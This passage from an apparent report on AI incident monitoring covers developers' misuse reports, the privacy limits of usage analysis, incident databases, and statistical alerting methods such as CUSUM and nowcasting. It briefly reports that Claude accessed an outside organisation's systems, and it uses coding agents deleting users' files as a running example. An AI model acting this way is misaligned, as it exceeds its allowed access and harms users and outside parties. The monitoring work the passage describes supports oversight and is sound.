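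Anthropic doesn't give the date of the ban, but the report covers activity that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so the ban came at least 81 days after the articles of 11 September. Anthropic describes this as early because most of the articles had attracted little visible engagement. The ban may have come before the articles did much harm, but by then the network had published at least 8,913 of them in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake accounts on X were commenting on them.

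A developer can sometimes act early. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf, and found no evidence that the later, more intrusive stages had been used on real targets. Outside tips also help developers find misuse. Two of the nine influence operations in the report came to light this way, one through a group that investigates Russian mercenaries and the other through OpenAI.

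Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines information from Gemini with Google's own research and the work of its subsidiary Mandiant, which investigates computer break-ins for customers. Mandiant's work gives Google information from some victims, which a company with only conversation records lacks. Google said when it announced the report that it had found an attacker with a previously unknown software exploit, probably developed with AI, and that the discovery may have prevented a wide-scale attack.

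Like the companies' post-mortems, these reports cover only cases that a company found and chose to publish. Anthropic says its 2026 cases are the most notable and novel activity it has found, rather than typical misuse. In an earlier report, Anthropic (2025) called its safety measures "generally effective". That may be true, but it can't be tested using only selected cases that the company caught. In a fairer test, outsiders would run harmless imitations of known campaigns without telling the monitoring staff, then count how many the staff caught and how quickly.

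### What usage data misses

Offenders often divide their work between services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts for videos, apparently for use with other companies' models. OpenAI never saw the videos, and the company whose model made them may have seen only harmless-looking requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also observes that threat activity seldom stays on one platform. Companies can reduce the problem by sharing what they find, but only once someone has noticed part of the operation. For example, a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to an account producing fake grassroots posts in Kenya.

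Usage data also stops when the conversation ends, so Anthropic relies on public reporting and other companies' data to learn what an influence operation did after it launched. A conversation that leads to an accident may even look like a success in the data, for example if a chatbot gives someone the wrong dose of a medicine and the person thanks it.

Usage data omits some customers' conversations entirely. Some organisations have *zero-retention* agreements, under which the developer doesn't keep their data. When Tamkin and colleagues described Clio's use for safety, it covered consumer accounts and part of the traffic from companies using the API, but not trusted organisations with these agreements. A hospital or a bank has good reason to want such an agreement, and an AI mistake there could be especially harmful. In principle, a classifier could still check these conversations as they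 happened, but nobody could search them later after learning of a new fault.

When people download models and run them themselves, the developer can't measure how much they use them, so it couldn't calculate a rate of harm even if every victim came forward. Someone banned by one company can also switch to such a model, and in that company's records this would look the same as giving up.

### The privacy objection

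People tell chatbots things they might not tell a friend, and many would object to a company searching those conversations, even for a good reason. A leak could expose a user's illness or business plan, and a false flag could lead an employee to read an innocent person's messages. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that some users may find a system like Clio invasive and trust AI assistants less. Users who feel watched may also avoid asking for help when they need it.

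Developers can reply that they look at groups instead of individuals. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final clusters. For the 2026 trial, Anthropic gave the clusters to privacy researchers at Imperial College London, who tried for two weeks to identify users and failed. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to require more users per cluster.

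In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio containing synthetic medical conversations and recovered the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and is exploring better filters and tighter access, but it considers such an attack on the real system far too difficult to be worthwhile. Annamalai and colleagues respond that privacy shouldn't depend on an attack being impractical, and they doubt that better filters will be enough without a formal guarantee. Their results partly support Anthropic's view, since fewer conversations were vulnerable when the collection was large.

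The formal guarantee they have in mind is *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much the published results can change when one person's data is added or removed. *Urania* (2025), which Kairouz also co-wrote, describes a system similar to Clio that provides this guarantee by using only keywords that several conversations share. This protection works well for research on common uses of AI, but it unavoidably limits early warning, because an incident that has happened to only one person can barely affect the results.

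According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, the company uses a different version of Clio for safety work, and staff can link its results to individual accounts. This version leaves out the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, which are meant to prevent such links. Its main protection is that only a small number of authorised staff can see the results. Staff also review a suspicious cluster before acting on it, so Clio can't ban anyone by itself. These are sensible limits, but users have to trust the company to keep to them. The Imperial College audit didn't check whether it does, because the audit covered only the data that Anthropic shared with outsiders.

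Deleting conversations quickly would reduce the damage from a leak or a dishonest employee. It would also prevent searches of old records like the one in August 2026, which found that Claude had accessed an outside organisation's systems in January. That search would have found nothing if the only evidence had been in a customer's conversation that Anthropic deleted after 30 days.

For some faults, a developer could avoid this choice by deleting the text after a month and keeping daily counts for longer. For example, a daily count of how often customers on each version of a coding agent restored a deleted folder contains almost nothing private, but could still show when the deletions began.

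## Can incident databases calibrate a warning system?

Companies keep counts like these internal, so outsiders who want to test a warning system need a public record of past incidents. There are two large ones. With a good record, designers could *calibrate* the system, which means checking its alerts against known events, estimating how many events it misses, and setting its thresholds accordingly. The Loss of Control Observatory team criticises such databases for being slow, but speed matters less for calibration. An old incident is as useful as a new one if the record is reasonably complete and the dates are right.

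### How the two main databases collect incidents

The AI Incident Database began in 2018 as a spreadsheet, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a talk by the head of the organisation that runs the database. Anyone can submit a report, which is usually a news article, and human editors decide which incident it belongs to. By May 2026 the database held 6,173 reports. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents that spring and found that 123 named people had sent in 84% of the submissions. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm, and the editors don't rule on whether each allegation is true.

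The OECD's automated monitor takes its news from Event Registry, which processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. According to the OECD, a small language model discards events that seem unrelated to AI harm, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article in the same way, and the event gets the most common label. Another model fills in details such as the country and the type of harm. Finally, software finds the ten most similar existing entries, and a model checks whether the new event belongs with any of them.

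At the end of June 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 16,133 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many entries as the AI Incident Database. Much of the difference comes from their counting methods. Hazards made up more than a third of the OECD's total in the spring. The monitor also adds articles to an event for only four days, so a lawsuit filed a year after a death is likely to become a second entry.

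Some entries describe no harm. In the OECD entry *AI-Powered Social Media Alert Enables Police to Prevent Teen Suicide*, Meta's software detected an 18-year-old's post about suicide on Instagram and alerted the Indian police, who reached the teenager within 12 minutes. The monitor labelled this an AI incident because the system had "directly led to preventing injury or death". It also lists as a hazard cameras that warn lifeguards in German swimming pools when someone may be drowning, although no emergency had occurred. In both cases the model correctly identified an AI system and a danger, but did not account for the system's role in reducing that danger. A city that installed many such systems could therefore look more dangerous.

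Dates also need care, because incidents can enter a database years after they happen. In September 2026, the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page showed a new entry about a Kansas police officer who had used a licence-plate reader to track his estranged wife. A local broadcaster had reported his arrest in October 2022. Another new entry concerned a knife attack in Zürich in October 2024, which the attacker reportedly planned with help from ChatGPT. That detail appeared in coverage of his trial almost two years after the attack.

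Other incidents have no clear date. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families. It is unclear when the faulty part of the algorithm came into use, or when the harm ended for families whose children went into foster care.

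The OECD's incident monitor switched from older machine-learning methods to language models in November 2024. The OECD has been relabelling earlier entries, but until it finishes, a jump in its counts around that date may reflect the new software rather than a rise in incidents.

### A test against California's collision reports

Self-driving cars are one of the few uses of AI with a good ground truth. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared these collision reports with the AI Incident Database's entries on self-driving cars, month by month. The paper says the comparison covers 85 months, but the dates it gives, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.

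The database had between zero and four incidents a month, while California had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, which means the database's count could account for only about 1.5% of the monthly variation in collisions. The press may report a crash late, so the researchers also tried shifting one series by up to six months. The highest correlation was 0.199, with a two-month shift, and it was not statistically significant.

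The researchers then tested whether the database could at least show what stage a problem had reached. They defined six phases, from no known incidents, through rapid expansion, to rare and under control. Simple rules assigned each month a phase based on how high the count was and whether it was rising. The researchers applied the rules to each of the two series separately, and the phases matched in 13 of the 85 months (15.3%).

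Some of those matches would happen by luck. Given how often each phase appeared in each series, chance alone would produce agreement in 9.7% of months. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The database's kappa was about 0.06, so agreement was only slightly better than chance.

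The database had no incidents in 46 of the months, but California had at least one collision in each of them, so those months could not match. Of the other 39 months, 13 matched, compared with about eight expected by chance. That is a little better than the kappa suggests, but a monitor that reports nothing in more than half of the months with collisions is of little use for early warning.

The researchers also found five change points, dates when the typical level of a series shifts, in the collision reports and three in the database. Only two matched. The database was misleading, for example, when Cruise, a robotaxi company, suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but the database's measure of risk rose slightly because the press was writing about the company. A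 warning system calibrated on those entries would have treated taking the cars off the road as an increase in risk.

Part of the mismatch arises because the two sources cover different incidents. The database includes Tesla's driver-assistance software, incidents in other states, and a navigation app that sent drivers towards a wildfire. California's reports cover only companies testing self-driving cars there. The phase labels are also fragile, since moving one threshold changes the label of 26 months. A fairer test would first remove the incidents that California's rules don't cover, but with so few entries a month, the agreement would probably still be weak.

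The authors removed the Tesla and out-of-state incidents, then read the remaining reports themselves. They picked out three turning points: Waymo's first recorded incident in California in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal. They conclude that informed readers can find changes that the statistics don't show.

This reading illustrates the idea but doesn't test it. The paper describes no independent panel and no attempt to keep the collision figures from the readers. Cruise's history was also well known by then. The closest change points in the collision reports are December 2021 and August 2023, six months and two months before the paper's dates for Cruise. In a proper test, people who had not seen the collision figures would read the entries and choose dates, and a statistical method would analyse the same filtered entries.

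### Deepfakes and the argument for expert panels

The same paper analyses 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so the paper's substitute for exposure is the number of stars (a kind of bookmark) that programmers had given to eight deepfake and voice-cloning tools on GitHub. Each star's weight halves every 24 months, and the paper also adjusts for how often people searched for "deepfake" on Google. The adjusted level of incidents shifted upwards in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged, and averaged 0.43 standard deviations above normal over the remaining 43 months.

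This apparent year's warning comes from a shift that the method found by looking back from 2025. Between October 2021 and December 2022 the database had only about 0.7 deepfake incidents a month, so it's hard to see how anyone could have detected the shift at the time. Its date also depends on the researchers' choices. In their own checks, the main shift falls in September 2021 or February 2022. They link it to the release of face-swapping tools such as Roop, but their appendix credits Roop with a "viral explosion" in 2023, after the shift.

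The claim that deepfake risk never fell back is also uncertain. If the series is split into five periods instead of three, the estimated risk in the last eight months is back near its long-run average, even though incidents were most frequent in those months, at 13.2 a month. The paper does not establish whether the risk fell or the star count grew faster than the incidents.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* argues for expert panels partly because of these limits and partly because statistics can't show whether anyone is able to act. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, regulators knew whom to call, and the company stopped testing within nine days. But nobody can recall a deepfake tool that strangers have copied thousands of times. The paper therefore proposes that experts declare what phase a type of incident has reached, using the statistics as one input,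 much as health officials did during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its conference abstract describes the framework as a way to structure expert judgement, not replace it.

People may give such declarations more weight than the evidence deserves. In early 2026, an AI Incident Database blog post called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran a headline attributing a similar finding to a "study". A panel could make these statements more careful. It would suit questions that are not urgent, such as whether a type of fraud has become routine, but it could hardly meet quickly enough to deal with an incident that began the same day, such as a coding agent deleting files.

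### Separating harm from use

A simple formula shows the three things that a raw count mixes up:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per use × share recorded

The share recorded is especially hard to estimate because, according to Mengesha and colleagues, an incident must pass six stages to reach a database. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise AI's part in it, a record must survive, the record must reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's scope. If half of incidents got through each stage, only 1.6% would reach the database. If one stage then improved to let every incident through, the count would double even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

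Their method starts by making the question precise. A *SORT* question names the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and compares how fast they grew. The two trends place the question in one of four categories:

| | Harm per use falling | Harm per use rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
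| Exposure falling | Receding | Concentrating |

If the evidence can't show the direction of either trend, the answer is "unclassifiable".

Self-driving cars are again the easier case. American crash reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so reported crashes per mile fell by about 42%, which counts as mitigating.

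In the paper's main example, the subject is conversations between Americans and chatbots. The opportunity arises when the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year.

No source counts these conversations, so the researchers estimated their number from several partial sources. OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this share to the estimated number of American users of all the main chatbots. They inferred the share of bad responses from OpenAI's tests of its own models: about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

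| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Conversations with a bad response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Bad responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

The result is mitigating. Chatbots became safer per conversation, while the number of harmful conversations grew.

The trend is more believable than the totals. OpenAI's tests used especially challenging conversations, so applying the 60% to less challenging ones as well probably overstates the harm. If it overstates both years equally, the trend still holds. But the trend also depends on the assumption that other companies' chatbots improved when ChatGPT did, and according to the paper, ChatGPT's share of users was falling. An average across all users could also hide what happens to teenagers, who are involved in most of the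 well-known suicide cases.

To allow for these doubts, the researchers gave each estimate a range, which they set by rough guess. They assumed that the true harm was probably between half and double their figure, and that exposure could be off by a factor of 1.5. They drew random values from these ranges many times and classified each draw. The final weights were 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating. The method moves weight to "unclassifiable" when the draws disagree about a trend's direction, so these weights are not simple probabilities. Without that step, the same inputs give about 82% mitigating and 14% escalating.

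The databases contributed almost nothing to this answer, and an analyst who trusted either database's raw total would have been badly wrong. A search of the OECD's monitor found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three cases remained after the researchers removed general articles and duplicates. The AI Incident Database had 12 matches. One was a company statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and another was an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harms such as suicide. Together, these two entries raised the estimated harm from a handful of cases to at least 10,000.

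The paper also applies the method to AI-assisted attacks on large financial companies, wrongful arrests after facial recognition, and deepfake investment scams, but all three were unclassifiable. Even when the method works, comparing whole years is too slow for an early warning and hides changes within a year, such as the sharp improvement after July 2025. The method could still be useful for calibration. For example, if a warning system had raised more and more alerts about self-driving cars in 2025, the alerts would have correctly reflected the number of crashes, but users would have been wrong to conclude that the cars were getting worse.

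### Choosing categories

Incident databases are more useful for deciding what a warning system should look for than for calibrating it. Someone setting up a complaint monitor may not think to include a category for false entries in medical notes. The AI Incident Database has a case in which software that transcribes appointments reportedly added illegal drug use to an Australian patient's record. A designer can add the category without knowing how common such errors are.

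Researchers have already sorted some incidents by type of harm. One scheme in the AI Incident Database, from a Georgetown University centre, separates tangible harms such as injuries from intangible ones, and harms that have happened from those that might. Two people classify each incident independently and others review their work, according to the database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page. This takes time, and the scheme covered 214 of more than 750 incidents when Paeth and colleagues wrote their paper.

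Language models could speed this up. Mengesha and colleagues asked a model and a few people whether database entries matched two monitoring questions. On the question about chatbots, average agreement (kappa) was 0.81 between the model and the people and 0.68 among the people. The test was too small to show that the model is as reliable as a person, but it suggests that using a model for the first sort is reasonable.

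The categories will reflect what journalists cover. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and tracks how each theme's share of coverage changes. A theme's share can fall because another theme gets more coverage, so a falling share is not a reason to stop monitoring for that theme.

### Replaying past incidents

A *replay* tests a detector by feeding it old signals in the order they arrived. The Reddit study lacked this kind of test. The database supplies the incidents to look for, but the signals have to come from elsewhere, such as archived complaints or posts. The tester has to set the thresholds before the run starts. The invented software vendor did something similar when it worked out how much sooner a lower threshold would have raised the alert about deleted files. A replay of the whole year would also show how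 many extra alerts the lower threshold would have caused.

When a detector is tested on past incidents, it must receive only information that was available at the time. In a replay of October 2024, the Zürich attack should not appear as an AI incident, because ChatGPT's reported role only became public later. If the detector uses a language model as a classifier, and that model was trained on news stories about the incident, it may recognise the early complaints more readily than it would have at the time. A model trained before the incident would give a fairer result.

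When the warning system uses the database's own counts as its signal, the replay also has to reproduce the reporting delays. Entries on self-driving cars arrived an average of 170 days after the event, while those on deepfakes since 2021 had a median delay of one day. *Nowcasting* corrects for these delays by estimating how many recent incidents have yet to arrive. If a fifth of a month's incidents usually reach the database by the end of that month, three entries give an estimate of 15 incidents. A fourth entry, which may be due to chance, raises the estimate to 20 and can easily set off a false alert. McGregor concludes that nowcasting AI incidents is possible "but also super hard".

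A replay measures sensitivity only for incidents that someone found and recorded. A detector tuned on them may improve only at finding the kinds of incidents that reach the news. Precision is harder to measure, because an alert on a day with no matching entry may be false or may have found an incident that no journalist covered. The database can't show which, so the tester has to investigate a sample of these alerts.

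There may also be too few incidents of any one kind to measure a detector's sensitivity precisely. A detector that catches 8 out of 10 replayed incidents has an apparent sensitivity of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. With 80 out of 100, the interval is about 71% to 87%. A database of 1,460 incidents may contain only a handful in which a coding agent deleted someone's files. For faults in AI products, company post-mortems may be more useful than either database, because they often record when the fault started and when the first complaints arrived.

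### Estimating what every source missed

The overlap between two sources' incident records can indicate how many incidents both missed. This method is called *capture-recapture*, and biologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then check how many fish in the next catch have marks.

Suppose one source lists 60 incidents involving coding agents, another lists 40, and 12 appear in both. The second source found 12 of the first source's 60, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all incidents, its 40 must be 20% of the total, which is therefore 200:

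60 × 40 / 12 = 200

Together the sources contain 88 different incidents (60 + 40 − 12), so about 112 of the estimated 200 appear in neither. The small overlap makes the estimated total rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 120 to 265.

The calculation assumes that the two databases are independent, meaning that an incident listed in one is no more likely than other incidents to be listed in the second. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor don't meet this condition, because both depend mainly on news articles, and Mengesha and colleagues think that their sources probably overlap substantially.

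Suppose there were 200 incidents but the press covered only 80. One database includes 60 of those 80, and the other includes 40. If the databases were compiled independently from news reports, about 30 incidents will appear in both, and the estimate will be 60 × 40 / 30 = 80. This is the correct number of incidents covered by the press, but it omits the other 120. Someone who took 80 as the total would conclude that the first database included 75% of all incidents, when it included only 30%.

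The estimate can also be too high. If one source covered mostly English-language news and the other mostly Portuguese, few incidents would appear in both, which would inflate the estimate. Poor matching has the same effect. If the analyst failed to recognise six of the 12 shared incidents because the titles differed, the estimate would double to 400. The OECD's duplicate entries would distort it further unless someone merged them first.

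A better pair of sources would record incidents discovered in different ways. For example, a vendor could compare customers' complaints about deleted files with its records of folders restored from backups. Even these aren't fully independent, since a customer who loses something important is more likely both to complain and to look for a backup. That would make the overlap too large and the estimate of total incidents too low, so the vendor could treat the result as a rough minimum.

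## How does a stream of reports become an alert?

The coding agent's vendor chose its alert threshold by hand, setting it at five similar complaints within 48 hours and later lowering it to two. This works for a complaint as rare as a deleted folder, because almost any number of them is unusual, but not for a common one such as "The answers are wrong". If 100 of those arrive on a typical day, the vendor needs to know how much the daily number normally varies before it can tell whether 115 is a bad sign.

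Public health agencies have the same problem with daily counts of coughs and fevers. As Allévius and Höhle (2017) explain in *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks*, the most common methods predict what today's count would be without an outbreak, then measure how far the actual count is from that prediction.

### Estimating what is normal

The simplest version comes from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It takes the mean and standard deviation (a measure of the usual variation) of the last seven days, and raises an alert if today's count is above

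limit = mean + 3 × standard deviation

Seven days are too few to estimate either number well. If the vendor knew both exactly and its counts followed a bell curve, chance alone would push the count over the limit on 0.13% of days, or about once in 740 days. With estimates from seven days, Allévius and Höhle put the rate at 1.55%, or once in 65 days. Small counts raise it further. In one of their examples, with only one or two cases in each period, the rule gives a false alarm 9.5% of the time.

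A short baseline also adapts to the problem it should detect. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (2014) shows this with a German salmonella outbreak, which raised the limit so much that the method would have missed a smaller outbreak just afterwards. A slow rise may never trigger an alert, because the baseline rises with it. If complaints increase by one a day, today's count is always only four above the average of the previous seven days.

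A longer baseline solves some of these problems, but then the vendor has to allow for weekly cycles and growth. Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, describe a method called RAMMIE, which England's public health agency used on its daily data. In simplified form, it estimates

expected count = usual level × weekday factor × month factor × holiday factor

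Suppose the vendor averages 100 complaints a day, with a factor of 1.3 for Mondays and 0.5 for Sundays. A Monday with 130 complaints is then ordinary, but a Sunday with 100 is double the expected 50 and about seven standard deviations above that, even though it matches the overall average.

RAMMIE gave many more false alerts on some rising series until the researchers added a term for long-term growth. For an AI product, dividing complaints by sessions is usually better than adding a growth term, which can't distinguish a gain in customers from a model that is slowly getting worse.

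### A daily limit and a running total

Suppose that after these adjustments the vendor expects 100 complaints a day, with a standard deviation of 10. A faulty update then raises the average to 108. The *departure* on any day is the count minus 100, divided by 10, so the update raises the average departure from 0 to 0.8 standard deviations.

With a limit of three standard deviations, a count above 130 raises an alert. Before the update, this happens by chance on 0.135% of days, or once in 741 days. After it, 130 is only 2.2 standard deviations above the new average, and the count exceeds it on 1.39% of days. The average delay before an alert is therefore 1/0.0139, or about 72 days, and one time in ten it would be more than five months.

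The daily limit is slow because it ignores what happened yesterday. Thirty consecutive days at 108 would be very unlikely by chance, but none of them would be above 130. A *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the excess:

today's total = yesterday's total + today's departure − allowance

If the result is negative, the total returns to zero. The system raises an alert when the total passes a threshold. The allowance stops ordinary variation from accumulating. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart* (Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay, 2024) sets it at half the size of the rise to be detected. Here that is 0.4 standard deviations, and a suitable threshold is 5.7.

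Each day, the vendor subtracts 104 from the number of complaints, adds the result to a running total, and raises an alert when the total passes 57. If the first five days after the update bring 112, 103, 97, 118 and 109 complaints, the totals are 8, 7, 0, 14 and 19. The total now rises by an average of four a day, so it should reach 57 about two weeks after the update.

A standard approximation, which Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay also use, gives the average time to an alert more precisely:

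average days = (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

Here Δ is the average departure minus the allowance, and b is the threshold plus 1.166, so a threshold of 5.7 gives a b of 6.866. Δ is −0.4 before the update and +0.4 after it.

| | Daily limit of 130 | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between false alerts | 741 days | 739 days |
| Average delay after the rise to 108 | 72 days | 14 days |

These figures apply when the daily counts follow a bell curve, are independent of each other, and keep a standard deviation of 10, and when the rise is sudden and lasting. They also depend on the CUSUM's total being zero when the rise begins and on the vendor knowing the normal average exactly.

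The last assumption matters most. If the normal average is really 102, the CUSUM will add up the small daily error and give a false alert every 148 days instead of every 739. The daily limit is less sensitive to this mistake and would give a false alert every 391 days. A CUSUM is therefore a good choice only if the vendor has an accurate baseline.

A daily limit is also slightly faster for a large jump. In a table from the statistical software company JMP, with somewhat different settings, a daily limit detects a rise of four standard deviations in 1.2 days on average, compared with 2.0 for a CUSUM. For a rise of one standard deviation, the daily limit takes 44 days and the CUSUM about 10. The vendor could run both, but would get nearly twice as many false alerts.

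*Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) gives an example from escalator maintenance, where the times between faults and the repair times had both become shorter. By the 16th observation, the CUSUM was high enough to raise an alert even at a setting that allows one false alert in about 3,000 observations. The simple limit never raised an alert, even at a setting that allows one false alert in 50 observations.

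### Watching many slices at once

One false alert in two years is tolerable for a single series, but a vendor may want to monitor complaints separately by version, country, operating system and type of task. At these settings, 1,000 series would produce about 1.35 false alerts a day. If the series were independent, there would be at least one false alert on 74% of days.

The standard remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the acceptable false-alert rate by the number of series. Keeping the total at one false alert in 740 days would allow each of the 1,000 series only one in 740,000 days. For a rise of 0.8 standard deviations, this stricter rate would increase the CUSUM's average delay from 14 days to about 36 days, and the daily limit's from 72 days to about 55 years.

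A less strict method, the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, limits the expected share of flagged series that are false alarms. It ranks the series by how unlikely their counts would be if nothing were wrong. With 1,000 series and a limit of 10%, the probability cutoff is 0.0001 for the most extreme count, 0.0002 for the next, and so on. The procedure flags every series down to the last one that meets its cutoff. This helps when one fault affects 50 slices at once, but when a fault affects only one slice, the procedure is almost as strict as Bonferroni.

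Monitoring only the total number of reports can miss a small fault. The first of Anthropic's server faults in August 2025 initially affected about 0.8% of one model's requests. Suppose the vendor's eight extra complaints a day all come from an unusual setup that accounts for 1% of sessions and normally produces one complaint a day. Complaints from that setup rise ninefold, but the total rises by only 8%.

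This more than makes up for the correction. If the vendor splits its 100 daily complaints in ten different ways, with 100 slices each time, it has 1,000 slices that average one complaint a day. The bell curve is a poor approximation for counts this small, so the vendor should use the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events. A threshold of nine complaints would then give about one false alert in 890 days across all 1,000 slices. Once the fault begins, the affected slice reaches nine on 54% of days, so the average delay is less than two days.

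Real slices would be less even, but disease data supports the principle. In *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*, Jackson, Baer and colleagues (2007) added simulated outbreaks of the same sizes to busy and quiet series of daily hospital cases. The best method found 85% of the outbreaks in a series that averaged two cases a day, and 28% in one that averaged 60.

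The vendor can only divide complaints by details it has recorded, and a fault that affects everyone equally will show up best in the total, so it makes sense to monitor the total as well as the separate groups. Allévius and Höhle describe researchers who tracked fox rabies in the 26 districts of a German state, in three larger regions, and in the state as a whole, and could identify the districts where an outbreak occurred in March 2000.

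Meta takes slicing much further to find software changes that waste computing power. *FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that monitors about 800,000 series. An increase of 0.005 percentage points in a service's total processor use is practically invisible, but if it comes from a part of the program that accounts for 0.1% of the total, it is a 5% increase in that part.

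### Finding when a change began

An alert on Thursday doesn't mean that the fault started on Thursday. *Change-point detection* looks back over a series for the date when its average shifted. It tries each possible date, fits one average before it and another after it, and measures how much better two averages fit the data than one. For daily counts with a known standard deviation, the improvement is

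D = (n₁ × n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)) × ((m₂ − m₁) / standard deviation)²

where n₁ and n₂ are the number of days before and after the date, and m₁ and m₂ are the averages. The date with the largest D is the best estimate of when the change happened.

Suppose the vendor has 30 days that average 100, followed by 14 days that average 108. D is 9.5 × 0.64, or 6.1. FBDetect tests at the 1% level, which requires D to be above 6.6, so the vendor would need about two more days of data. The vendor should set a higher cutoff, because the highest D among 43 possible dates will often be large by chance.

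Some methods look for several changes in one series. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* applied one of them, *PELT*, to self-driving cars and deepfakes. PELT subtracts a penalty for each change point so that it doesn't split the series at every small movement. With a lower penalty, it finds more changes, including more false ones.

Most real shifts are temporary, with causes such as server failures, changes in traffic or a busy afternoon for customers. *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale* (Wang, Chow et al., 2025) reports that 99.7% of the changes flagged by standard change-point detection at Meta would be false alarms. Meta's FBDetect system therefore checks whether each change persists and whether a regular cycle explains it, then merges changes that probably have the same cause. In one month on one large platform, it reduced about four million change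 points to 217 reports for developers. Developers gave a clear verdict on 70 of these and judged 49 to be real.

Of the 21 false reports, 15 were *cost shifts*, in which programmers had moved work from one part of a program to another without increasing the total. Complaints can move between categories in the same way. If the vendor adds a "lost files" option to its feedback form, customers who used to choose "other" will start choosing it. The vendor can check for this by looking at the combined total for the two categories.

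Waiting to see whether a change persists also delays the alert. FBDetect checks for large changes on that platform every 30 minutes without this wait, but allows an extra six hours for small ones. An AI vendor could similarly send an alert about deleted files immediately but wait a day before sending one about slightly worse answers.

### Reports that arrive late

The date of a change is less certain when people report problems late. Some customers will notice a missing folder at once, and others a few days later. If the vendor sorts complaints by the day the deletion happened, the most recent days will always show too few. *Value of evidence from syndromic surveillance with cumulative evidence from multiple data* points out that such delays can keep a count below the threshold until most reports have arrived, so that an agency detects an outbreak late or misses it.

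The vendor can correct for this by nowcasting, as with incident databases, if it knows what share of reports should have arrived by now. Tariq, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Nowcast-It*, estimate that share from past delays. For each delay of x days, they calculate

g(x) = reports that took exactly x days / reports that took x days or less

The estimate of g(x) uses only events that happened at least x days ago, because including more recent events would make delays look shorter than they are. The share of reports that arrive on the same day as the event is the product (1 − g(1)) × (1 − g(2)) × …, continued up to the longest delay.

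Suppose every complaint arrives within two days, with g(1) = 0.375 and g(2) = 0.2. The share that arrives on the same day is then (1 − 0.375) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.5, or 50%. If 60 complaints about today's failures have arrived so far, the estimated total is 60 / 0.5 = 120.

Doubling the count also doubles its random variation. If complaints normally follow a Poisson distribution, today's standard deviation is about 14 instead of 10, so a three-standard-deviation limit should be about 142 instead of 130.

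Reporting delays also change over time. Tariq and colleagues estimate them from recent weeks only, using data from the 2018 Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where conflict disrupted reporting. For an AI product, a new report button could shorten delays. If it raised the share of complaints received the same day from 50% to 80%, and the vendor still divided the same-day count by 0.5, a normal day with 100 complaints would look like one with 160.

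The vendor could avoid the correction by counting complaints by the day they arrive. This is simpler and may be good enough for raising an alert, but it obscures when the fault began, which the vendor needs to know to find the cause.

### Matching alerts to releases

Once the vendor has estimated when a problem started, it can look up what changed just before. Suppose complaints about wrong answers rose on a Tuesday, give or take a day. The vendor's log lists a price increase for all customers on Monday and a new version for 40% of customers on Tuesday. It also records that the language model's supplier replaced the model for everyone on Wednesday.

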